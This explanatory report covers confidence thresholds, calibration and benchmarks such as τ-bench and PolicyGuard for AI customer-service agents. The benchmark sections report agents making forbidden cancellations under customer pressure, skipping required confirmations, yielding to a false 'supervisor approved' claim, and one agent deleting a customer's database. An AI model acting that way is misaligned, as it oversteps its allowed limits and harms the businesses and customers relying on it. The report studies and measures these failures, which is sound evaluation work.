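With V = $5, C = $45 and E = $5, the threshold is (45 − 5)/(5 + 45) = 0.8. At 90% confidence, answering breaks even on average, which is better than paying $5 for a hand-over. At 70%, answering loses an average of $10, so the hand-over is cheaper. The benchmark rule is the special case where V is 1, E is 0 and C is t/(1−t).

Discrimination lowers the net cost when the 0.8 threshold is applied to 100 questions. The constant version's confidence never reaches 80%, so it passes every question to staff, at a cost of $500. The overconfident version answers every question and loses $750. The informative version answers 60 questions and passes 40 to staff. It gains $285 from right answers, loses $135 on wrong ones and spends $200 on staff, for a net cost of $50.

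The threshold should change with the question and the cost of a hand-over. If a wrong answer about in-flight meals costs only $5, the threshold falls to zero and the assistant may as well always answer. If a storm fills the phone queue and raises the cost of a hand-over to $20, the refund threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The calculation assumes that staff resolve the cases they receive. That assumption needs its own test, and it is the central question about the Home Office's asylum summaries.

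### Where the confidence comes from

The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but the results can be very poor. In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard academic test, according to Kalai and colleagues. No model had reached 30% accuracy, so the models with such large errors were giving high confidence to answers that were mostly wrong. This result is weak evidence about current models on routine refund questions, but it is a good reason to check a stated percentage before using it in the formula above.

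A second source is the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Pretraining tends to make these probabilities fairly well calibrated, and the evidence the Nature paper cites for this includes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Later training can undo this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that fine-tuning often sharpens the probabilities, making the model appear more certain.

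Token probabilities also depend on wording. If a model gives "24 hours" a probability of 60% and "one day" 30%, its confidence in the answer is 90%, because both phrases mean the same thing, but neither figure shows this. Token probabilities therefore suit yes-or-no questions and fixed categories better than paragraphs about refund rules.

Agreement across samples avoids the wording problem by comparing meanings. The system answers the same question more than once and declines if the answers conflict. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays would have failed this check. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on SimpleQA, in which each model wrote two answers and then judged whether they were consistent. The shares of wrong answers in this table follow from the paper's accuracy and net scores:

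| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones for GPT-5, but a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would show only GPT-5's fall from 49% to 42%. At the airline's prices, the check would have improved the result for all four models, but only Gemini 3 Pro would then have cost less than passing every question to staff. SimpleQA's questions are obscure and the models had no help pages to consult, so an airline's results could be much better.

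Checking whether a model's answers agree misses errors that the model repeats. In ten trials by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 always answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and the right answer is one. In a RAG system, every answer may also repeat outdated information from a page that the search keeps returning. The check also requires generating a second answer and comparing the two.

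A separate predictor is a second model, usually smaller, that estimates whether an answer is right. An airline could train one on graded conversations, using clues such as the topic, the age of the retrieved page and how closely that page matches the question. If the airline runs the language model itself, it can also use the model's internal activations, the numbers computed while producing an answer. Kalai and colleagues cite research from 2022 showing that these activations carry information about accuracy. This evidence is older and less direct than the evidence for agreement. The predictor also needs many graded examples, but it can learn local weaknesses, such as frequent errors on tickets bought through travel agencies.

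An airline can compare all four methods on the same graded answers, using AUROC to find which one best separates right answers from wrong ones. It can then correct that method's calibration.

### A benchmark that deducts points

AA-Omniscience applies a penalty of 1 to factual questions from business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions. Models get no documents or search tools, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partly correct, and the model declines a questions, then

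net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by declining every question. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores have risen quickly since then. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 understates the progress.

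Those two figures also imply that Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 − 67) and gave partial answers or declined on only about 9%. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not. Its lead comes more from answering many questions correctly than from declining at the right time.

The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. With 79% right and 12% wrong, Fable 5.2 would score 43 with a penalty of 3, but about −29 with a penalty of 9. The model might decline to answer more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so its actual score could differ. Still, a firm that loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as it earns from a right one should not treat the score of 67 as a measure of safety.

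The benchmark's hallucination rate is even easier to misread, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, i/(p + i + a). Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third with 8%. In June 2026, another tiny model led with 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. A buyer should therefore read the rate alongside accuracy.

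AA-Omniscience is now one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues wanted, who argue that developers will ignore penalties that appear only in specialist hallucination tests.

### Errors that carry no warning

Most chatbot users see no confidence percentage and have to judge the chatbot's confidence from its wording. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Which? tested ChatGPT by asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and confidently gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules.

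The British fact-checking charity Full Fact ran a longer test in 2026. For ten weeks, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day and scored the answers on five criteria, including whether they communicated uncertainty and whether they stayed consistent. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October, covers 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions.

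The failures included outdated figures and policies presented as current. Several chatbots also described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and a handful of answers were clearly inconsistent over time. Full Fact did not measure numerical confidence, so its findings do not show how well calibrated the chatbots were. An agreement check might catch an answer that changes between Sunday and Monday, but not an old benefit rate that the chatbot repeats every day.

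### Annoyed users, trained confidence and unfamiliar questions

A company may worry that customers will stop using an assistant that keeps saying "I don't know", but mistakes also seem to reduce trust. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that, among Britons who use AI to find facts, 35% of those who rarely or never encounter hallucinations rate their trust in chatbots at six or more out of ten, compared with 21% of those who encounter them often. This is only a correlation, and the survey did not compare wrong answers with refusals.

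The worry is still reasonable, and the formula can account for it. If each hand-over also costs the airline $3 in goodwill, E rises from $5 to $8 and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.74. The assistant could also do better than just refusing, by asking whether the customer booked through an agency, or by giving the general rule and passing on only the uncertain part.

Training can also make a model's stated confidence look more reliable than it is. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that training on human ratings rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Training a model to reduce ECE would not solve this, because the model could get a perfect score by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time, as the constant assistant does.

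The Brier score is harder to game. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected score is lowest when q equals p. With a true probability of 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.24 and reporting 90% gives 0.33. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score on any question the score covers. A developer can still tune a model to the questions in a public test, which is a reason for buyers to keep some of their own questions private.

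Good calibration on public questions may also fail to carry over to a firm's own cases. On AA-Omniscience, net scores for public and private questions are almost identical across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the public questions, but both sets contain the same kind of question. Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so even a change of subject can alter the ranking. The ODI measured how often 11 models declined questions about British government services, and warned that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. An airline's private refund rules are even further from public general knowledge than government services are. Agents add another difficulty because their confidence has to cover a whole series of actions, as in Princeton's reliability study.

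The airline therefore has to check confidence against its own graded answers, and small samples can mislead. If a perfectly calibrated system reports 75% confidence for a group of ten answers, the share it gets right will differ from 75% by about 11 percentage points on average through chance alone. It makes more sense to concentrate the grading near the threshold, where a small error in confidence changes the decision. If 80% of 200 answers just above the threshold are right, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way.

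## The τ-bench airline agent: measuring whether an agent follows company policy

An agent that can change bookings may break the airline's rules because a customer insists, or while reaching the right result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether agents follow a company's written policy while they talk to customers and change records. The team worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

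τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set in an airline. The airline tasks are the better test of policy adherence. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the instructions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, its success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%. On the shop tasks it fell only from 61% to 57%, because the model could handle most of them with common sense.

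### One cancellation request

The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has tools that read the database, such as one that looks up a reservation, and six that change it, such as one that cancels a reservation. Its instructions contain the airline's policy, which allows a cancellation only on one of four grounds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours
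- the airline cancelled the flight
- the ticket is in business class
- the customer bought travel insurance and is cancelling for health or weather reasons

The cancellation tool checks none of these, so it will cancel any reservation the agent names. Before any change, the agent must also list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the customer.

A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In an invented example, the customer booked an economy ticket three days ago without insurance, has changed plans and will keep asking for a refund. The conversation continues until the customer ends it or the agent has taken 30 actions.

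A program then compares the final database with the correct one. It also checks that the agent's replies contained any information the task required, such as a price. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. In our customer's case, the correct database is the original one, so an agent that gives in and cancels the ticket scores 0.

Agents sometimes give in. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on the airline tasks. In 58 of 300 runs (19%), the agent changed the database when it should have made no change. In one of those runs, the agent cancelled a reservation without establishing any of the four grounds for cancellation.

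### Scores since 2024

In the original test, GPT-4o scored highest, with 35% on the airline tasks and 61% on the shop tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the work themselves, such as turning off airplane mode when the agent asks. GPT-4.1 scored 56% on the airline tasks but only 34% on the phone company tasks. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher when the agent could operate the customer's phone itself, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding another person.

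*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports average scores on the airline tasks of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for GPT-5.4. All three developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

These averages combine two kinds of task, so an airline can't tell from them whether an agent is better at refusing requests than at changing bookings. Kang and colleagues count 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse and 26 in which it should make a change. An agent that refused every request would leave the database correct on all 24 refusal tasks, and so could score close to 48%, well above GPT-4o's 35% on the original version. GPT-5.4 passed 18 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four of its runs, but only 5 of the 26 action tasks.

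### Succeeding on every attempt

An average also hides whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt succeeded. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of this fraction over all tasks.

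Suppose our customer's neighbour is eligible to cancel a ticket, and an agent cancels it correctly in six of eight attempts. There are 70 ways to choose four attempts out of eight, and 15 ways to choose four of the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power would give (6/8)^4, or about 32%. That figure is too high on average, because it allows the same successful attempt to count more than once.

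Two agents can both average an 80% success rate even if one has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task and the other always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

first agent: pass^4 = 0.8^4 ≈ 41%

second agent: pass^4 = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 80%

The second agent is easier to manage. Once the airline has found the kind of request that always fails, it can send those requests to staff and let the agent handle the rest. It can't do this with the first agent, because any request could fail.

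Pass^k measures whether an agent repeats its results on the same task, not whether it gets the right result for k customers in a row. If each customer brings a randomly chosen task, both agents have a 41% chance of getting four in a row right, and both fail 20 customers in every 100. An airline still needs the average success rate to know how many customers its agent will fail.

Real agents fall between these two extremes. GPT-5.4 averaged 64% in the tests by Kang and colleagues. Its pass^4 would have been about 17% if it had a 64% chance of passing every task, and 64% if its results were perfectly repeatable. The measured pass^4 was 46%, so most of its successes were on tasks it could do reliably, but many were on tasks it completed only some of the time.

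Programmers often use a similarly named measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It reverses the ranking here, giving the first agent over 99% at k = 4 and the second 80%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep the one that works. It doesn't suit an airline agent, because a customer whose ticket is wrongly cancelled can't discard that attempt and use a better one. Pass^k covers only one aspect of reliability, and Princeton's study, covered in the next section, measures twelve.

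### Broken rules behind a correct database

Suppose a business-class customer intends to cancel a reservation but first asks what would happen, and the agent cancels it immediately without getting a "yes". The final database is still correct, so the agent scores 1. A refund agent that skipped an identity check would score 1 for the same reason. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accepted it because comparing databases is fast and objective.

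Later research suggests that agents often skip steps. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the changes agents made in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final database was correct, which they call near misses. Kang and colleagues applied a related measure to the 26 action tasks, counting changes that an agent made without first looking up something it needed, such as the reservation it was about to cancel. The rate was 34% for GPT-5.4, 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures include failed runs, so they don't measure how often a correct final database hides a violation, but they show that a score based only on the end state can miss a lot.

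*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from IBM, includes questions with a policy that limits which tools or document collections the agent may use. The scoring program checks compliance directly from the agent's log and fails any run that consulted a forbidden source, even if the answer is correct. An assistant told to take fares only from the booking system would fail if it read the right fare on an old web page. τ-bench's database comparison would miss this violation, because reading a page does not change the database.

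In some of VAKRA's questions, the policy rules out every source that contains the answer, so the agent should recognise that it cannot answer. The percentages in the results imply that there were 82 such questions. GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall, got four of them right (4.9%), and the best of the 11 models on these questions got 17%. GPT-5.5 got 41% right when the policy did not affect the answer, so its failures on questions it should have declined were not just due to long instructions.

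VAKRA's check is reliable because the log records every source an agent opens. The same approach would not work for a rule such as "get an explicit yes", because someone or something has to interpret the conversation. Neither VAKRA nor τ-bench tests what an agent does after it has broken a rule, which was the most important part of the incident in which an agent deleted a Replit customer's database.

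### Unreliable customers and ambiguous rules

The simulated customer causes some of the failures on the airline tasks. Barres and colleagues had annotators check 100 airline conversations for mistakes by the customer. The annotators found mistakes in 47, and in 13 the mistake made the task impossible, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the hidden instructions. If that 13% rate held for other agents, a perfect agent would score about 87%. Kang and colleagues simulated the customer with the same model, so the customer's mistakes may explain part of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's 82% and a perfect score.

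The policy itself causes other failures. Under its rules, the agent cannot change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but any customer can pay to move to a higher cabin. Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket for Monday wants to fly on Tuesday. The policy does not settle whether the agent may upgrade the ticket to economy first and then change the flight, but the scoring program accepts only one answer.

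In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) searched the policy for such gaps and then examined failed runs by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. Cao concluded that ambiguous rules affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the agent had to decide whether a customer with a delayed flight could have a compensation voucher without changing or cancelling the trip. All 12 attempts failed because the models treated changing or cancelling the trip as a requirement for the voucher, while the benchmark did not.

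The three models succeeded on 37% of attempts at the seven ambiguous tasks and 51% of attempts at the others. This comparison exaggerates the effect of ambiguity, because Cao confirmed a task as affected only if at least one attempt had failed. The differences between models are more informative. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on the clear tasks (65%) but the lowest on the ambiguous ones (32%). The other two models scored only about five points lower on the ambiguous tasks than on the clear ones. If the ambiguous tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should not have lost the most. But each model attempted the seven tasks only 28 times, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

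The benchmark's maintainers have reached a similar view. In their next version, τ³-bench, they revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list. They changed the customers' instructions and the expected answers but not the policy, so the upgrade-then-change manoeuvre is now right in one task and wrong in another. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy instead, which would settle the question for every task. A real airline should also clarify its policy before it tests an agent, since its human staff have probably been resolving the ambiguity in different ways too.

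### Checking conversations without an answer key

τ-bench can compare databases because somebody worked out the correct one for every task. An airline with thousands of live conversations a day has no such key, so companies often ask a judge model to read each transcript and decide whether the agent did its job. Im tested whether this is an adequate substitute, using 2,160 conversations from the airline and shop tasks.

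The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice. But it agreed with the database comparison on only 56% of conversations, and it passed 92% of the conversations that the comparison marked as failures. A company that checked only the judge's consistency would have missed this disagreement.

To find out which method was right, two people graded 120 of the conversations without seeing the automated verdicts. They decided separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly and whether it had complied with the policy. Im also tried giving the judge the policy, and tested a simple program that only checks whether the agent changed the database when it should have and left it alone otherwise. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human graders, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

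| Method | Task handled correctly | Policy followed |
|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | 81.8% | 65.3% |
| Judge model | 58.4% | 67.2% |
| Judge model with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| Simple change check | 76.6% | 59.5% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% |

On the task itself, the judge did barely better than a rule that passes every conversation. On policy compliance, none of the four methods beat that rule. The 68.8% figure has a 95% interval of about 59% to 78%, so the methods may not be worse than always answering "compliant", but there is no sign that they are better. Agreement is also an imperfect measure here, because always answering "compliant" never finds a violation. A method that found half of the violations but raised some false alarms could be more useful despite a lower score.

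The two people found policy compliance difficult to grade as well. They agreed on 65% of conversations at first, then met to settle their criteria, graded again and agreed on 74%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.31. Their new criterion was whether the final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. That is easier to judge than adherence throughout the task, on which they might have agreed less often. Im was one of the graders and the other worked at the same organisation, which is another reason to repeat the study.

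A stronger judge helped, but not in a simple way. The sample contained 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and 55 in which the graders found nothing wrong. Im gave several judges the full transcripts:

| Method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
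| Database comparison | 0 | 9 |

When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but wrongly failed almost three-quarters of the conversations that were fine. An airline using the mini judge would miss nearly every wrongful cancellation, while one using GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy would send most of its good conversations for review and save its staff very little work.

The simple change check also caught all 11, but this is almost true by definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for none. The check does not verify whether the agent cancelled the right ticket. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the graders thought the agent was wrong to change the database or leave it alone, mostly because the agent made an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time. Someone must also specify in advance which requests should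 lead to a change.

Im cites two other studies that support the same conclusion. In Advani's analysis of 9,876 runs from the same benchmark, judges' AUROC for identifying failed runs was at most 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. In Mohammadi's study, judges detected only 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct.

### Turning a clause into a condition

Im suggests replacing the single question "did the agent follow the policy?" with a separate condition for each clause, which a program can check against the events in the log. The cancellation clause would become:

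may cancel = no part of the trip flown AND (booked within 24 hours OR airline cancelled the flight OR business class OR (insured AND reason is health or weather))

For the customer who booked an economy ticket three days ago, the values are:

| Condition | Where the evidence is | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No part of the trip flown | Reservation and flight records | True |
| Booked within 24 hours | Reservation record | False |
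| Airline cancelled the flight | Flight record | False |
| Business class | Reservation record | False |
| Insured | Reservation record | False |
| Reason is health or weather | Conversation | False |

All four grounds are false, so any cancellation in the log is a violation.

Two more conditions require that the agent looked up the reservation before cancelling it and that the customer said "yes" after seeing the details. The business-class customer who was only asking satisfies the first formula but never said "yes", so this check fails a run that the database comparison would pass.

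A program can check everything except the customer's reason and the "yes". If an insured customer writes "I can't face the trip", a person or a judge model has to decide whether that is a health reason. This is a narrower task than judging a long conversation against several pages of rules. Im recommends keeping these interpretive questions separate and stating what it takes to resolve them. Nobody has yet shown that clause-by-clause checks agree better with human graders on these conversations, and Im describes building and validating such checks as an open problem.

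Kang and colleagues divided the airline policy into a manageable 43 requirements. A program can check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation, using only the details of the requested change. The other 29, including all five requirements for cancellations, depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

An airline that let a model write its conditions would need someone who knows the policy to review them. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn the policy into checklists, then compared the checklists with the policy by hand. The checklists stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight in part. They left out the rule against changing cabin after part of the trip has been flown, and gave the wrong free baggage allowance for some customers.

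The checker must also receive all the evidence. Im had a model check each change before the agent made it, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one shop conversation, the checker blocked a legitimate change to an order, repeatedly giving the reason that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was in the record, starting at character 950, but the software had passed on only the first 800 characters.

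### What PolicyGuard gains and costs

Kang and colleagues' system, PolicyGuard, also reviews changes before they happen, but it uses the conversation, the full policy and the checklist. The reviewer is a second copy of the agent's model. If it finds a problem, it blocks the change and gives the agent feedback on what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance, so the agent can fix the omission and try again. The table shows the results on the 50 airline tasks, each run four times.

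| Without → with PolicyGuard | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^4 | 46% → 58% | 72% → 78% | 48% → 60% |
| Refusal tasks always passed, of 24 | 18 → 24 | 23 → 24 | 18 → 24 |
| Action tasks always passed, of 26 | 5 → 5 | 13 → 15 | 6 → 6 |
| Average time per conversation | 32 s → 45 s | 39 s → 58 s | 68 s → 112 s |
| Cost of 200 conversations | $10.83 → $13.08 | $47.07 → $50.26 | $18.48 → $19.86 |

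PolicyGuard raised pass^4 by 12, 6 and 12 points. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, all of the gain came from refusals. PolicyGuard stopped these agents from giving in to customers, but it did not make them complete legitimate requests more reliably. This still helps if a wrongful refund costs much more than a failed request.

The extra cost is trivial, about one or two cents per conversation. The delay is more serious, since Gemini's average conversation took 45 seconds longer. Using a smaller model to review GPT-5.4's changes removed nearly all of the delay but halved the gain to 6 points.

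PolicyGuard also blocks some valid changes. In one conversation, the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the Gemini reviewer blocked the change because the reply was not the single word "yes". Gemini passed that task in all four runs without PolicyGuard, but only once with it. PolicyGuard also misses some skipped steps. With it in place, GPT-5.4 made 29% of its changes on the action tasks without a required lookup, down from 34% without it.

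With only 50 tasks, a gain of 12 points is six tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 2 to 24 points. Combining the three models gives firmer evidence that the improvement is real, but the improvement may not carry over to every business. When Kang and colleagues tried PolicyGuard with GPT-5.4 on the shop and phone-company tasks, pass^4 rose by about one point in each, which is one task out of 114.

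When the simulated customer claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request, GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four runs, down from 24 without the claim. GPT-5.4 without PolicyGuard passed 18 in both cases.

An airline can have its tools make some of these decisions instead of the model. Cao found two ambiguities in the shop's policy but no tasks that they affected, because the shop's tools enforce many of the rules. For example, once the agent has changed the items in an order, the tools reject any further change. An airline could build its cancellation tool to check the booking time, cabin, flight status and insurance, and to reject the request if no ground could apply. The tool would then reject the cancellation of our customer's economy ticket, however persuasive the customer was. The model would only have to judge an insured customer's reason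 and ask for a "yes".

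## Princeton's reliability study: does the same agent behave the same way twice?

An airline whose agent has handled one cancellation correctly still needs to know whether the next customer with the same request will get the same result. The pass^k measure partly answers this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of reliability and applied them to 15 models. The Princeton team took its ideas from industries where a failure can kill people, such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

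| Dimension | Question | Engineering practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Aviation rules require flight-critical software to behave deterministically |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Car and aircraft makers test what happens when sensors fail |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail |
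| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | US aviation guidance aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours |

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues could not calculate this for agents, because nobody can list all the requests, web pages and tools an agent will encounter. Their scores run from 0 to 1 but are not probabilities, so an agent that scores 0.84 does not necessarily work 84% of the time.

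### The experiment

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions with short, fixed answers, and answering them takes steps such as browsing the web and reading files. The airline set was cut from 50 tasks to 26 because earlier research had found errors in the rest. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since an agent that confidently solves a task appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

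The plan was to run every task five times under the same conditions, and then to change one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o reworded each task in five ways, imitating real users' typos and abbreviations.
- Tool calls failed at random, with a probability of 0.2, through timeouts, server errors and similar faults.
- Tools returned the same information in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

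After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also acted as a judge model and searched the logs for rule violations.

The published τ-bench results seem to come from three runs per task, not five. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks × 3). No whole number of successes in 130 runs (26 × 5) gives that percentage. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku, discussed below, also fit three runs per task.

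### Repeating a task

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, the possible scores are:

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

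An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so outcome consistency means little without accuracy. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark*. The first usually fails a task on every run, while the second usually succeeds.

A small number of runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If each result were a coin toss, the score should be 0, but a few tosses often come out mostly the same way, so the average score would be 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

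GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 on the airline tasks. Assuming three runs per task, it got the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. It was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, but Haiku had mixed results on only seven tasks, by the same assumption and calculation from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

The first version of the study measured outcome consistency with a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs scored no better than three. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers independently reported the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. Outcome-consistency figures quoted from the first version are therefore too low.

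*Trajectory consistency* compares the steps an agent takes in different runs of the same task. One score covers how often it uses each type of action, and another covers the order. Suppose a refund agent looks up the booking, checks the policy and pays, but in the next run pays before checking the policy. It has used the same actions, so only the order score falls. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for its choice of actions and 0.82 for their order. Other agents also tended to choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order, which makes their work harder to audit.

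*Resource consistency* measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. The formula is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged across resources. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, which correspond to typical variation of about 17% and 49% of the mean. A firm could budget fairly closely for work like the airline tasks, but would need a large reserve for work like GAIA.

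### Faults, formats and rewordings

The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% when customers reword their requests scores 68/80 = 0.85. The 15 agents on the dashboard averaged 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for rewordings. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents handled technical failures better than rewordings.

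The fault test was much milder than its 0.2 probability suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that return an error to the agent is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

A task with ten tool calls has only about a 19% chance of including one of these errors, while every task in the rewording test had new wording. So the scores do not show that agents handle faults better than rewordings, and the 0.97 is not a reliable guide to what an airline's agent will do when the booking system is down for an hour.

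Some rewordings also changed the question. In one of the paper's examples, the original asks for a city's population in "the most recent census data available", while a rewording asks only for "recent census data". An agent that used the previous census would have answered the new question reasonably but failed the test. The only filter the researchers describe removed leftover formatting and very short rewordings, so part of the 14% average loss may come from GPT-4o changing what the questions meant. An airline can avoid this problem by testing its agent on messages that real customers have written.

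Agents handled rewordings worse on GAIA, where the average score was 0.82, than on the airline tasks, where it was about 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has few possible actions, so a slight misunderstanding often leads to the same tool calls. On GAIA, a slight misunderstanding can lead the agent to run a different web search.

Like consistency, robustness can be high in a poor agent. Claude 3 Haiku has a robustness of 0.98 on the airline tasks, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97, because it succeeds only a fifth of the time and so has little accuracy to lose.

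### Knowing when it has failed

The predictability scores use the agents' own ratings of their confidence, which are the only confidence measure available to most firms that buy access to a model. Rabanser and colleagues use the three measures described in the section on confidence, but subtract the calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher scores are better.

Average calibration across the two benchmarks rose from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.77 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. This score depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. An agent that always claimed 90% confidence would score 0.27 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.81 at GPT-5.5's, without any change in how it judged its own work. GPT-5.5 scored higher than that, so some of the improvement probably came from better judgment of its own work.

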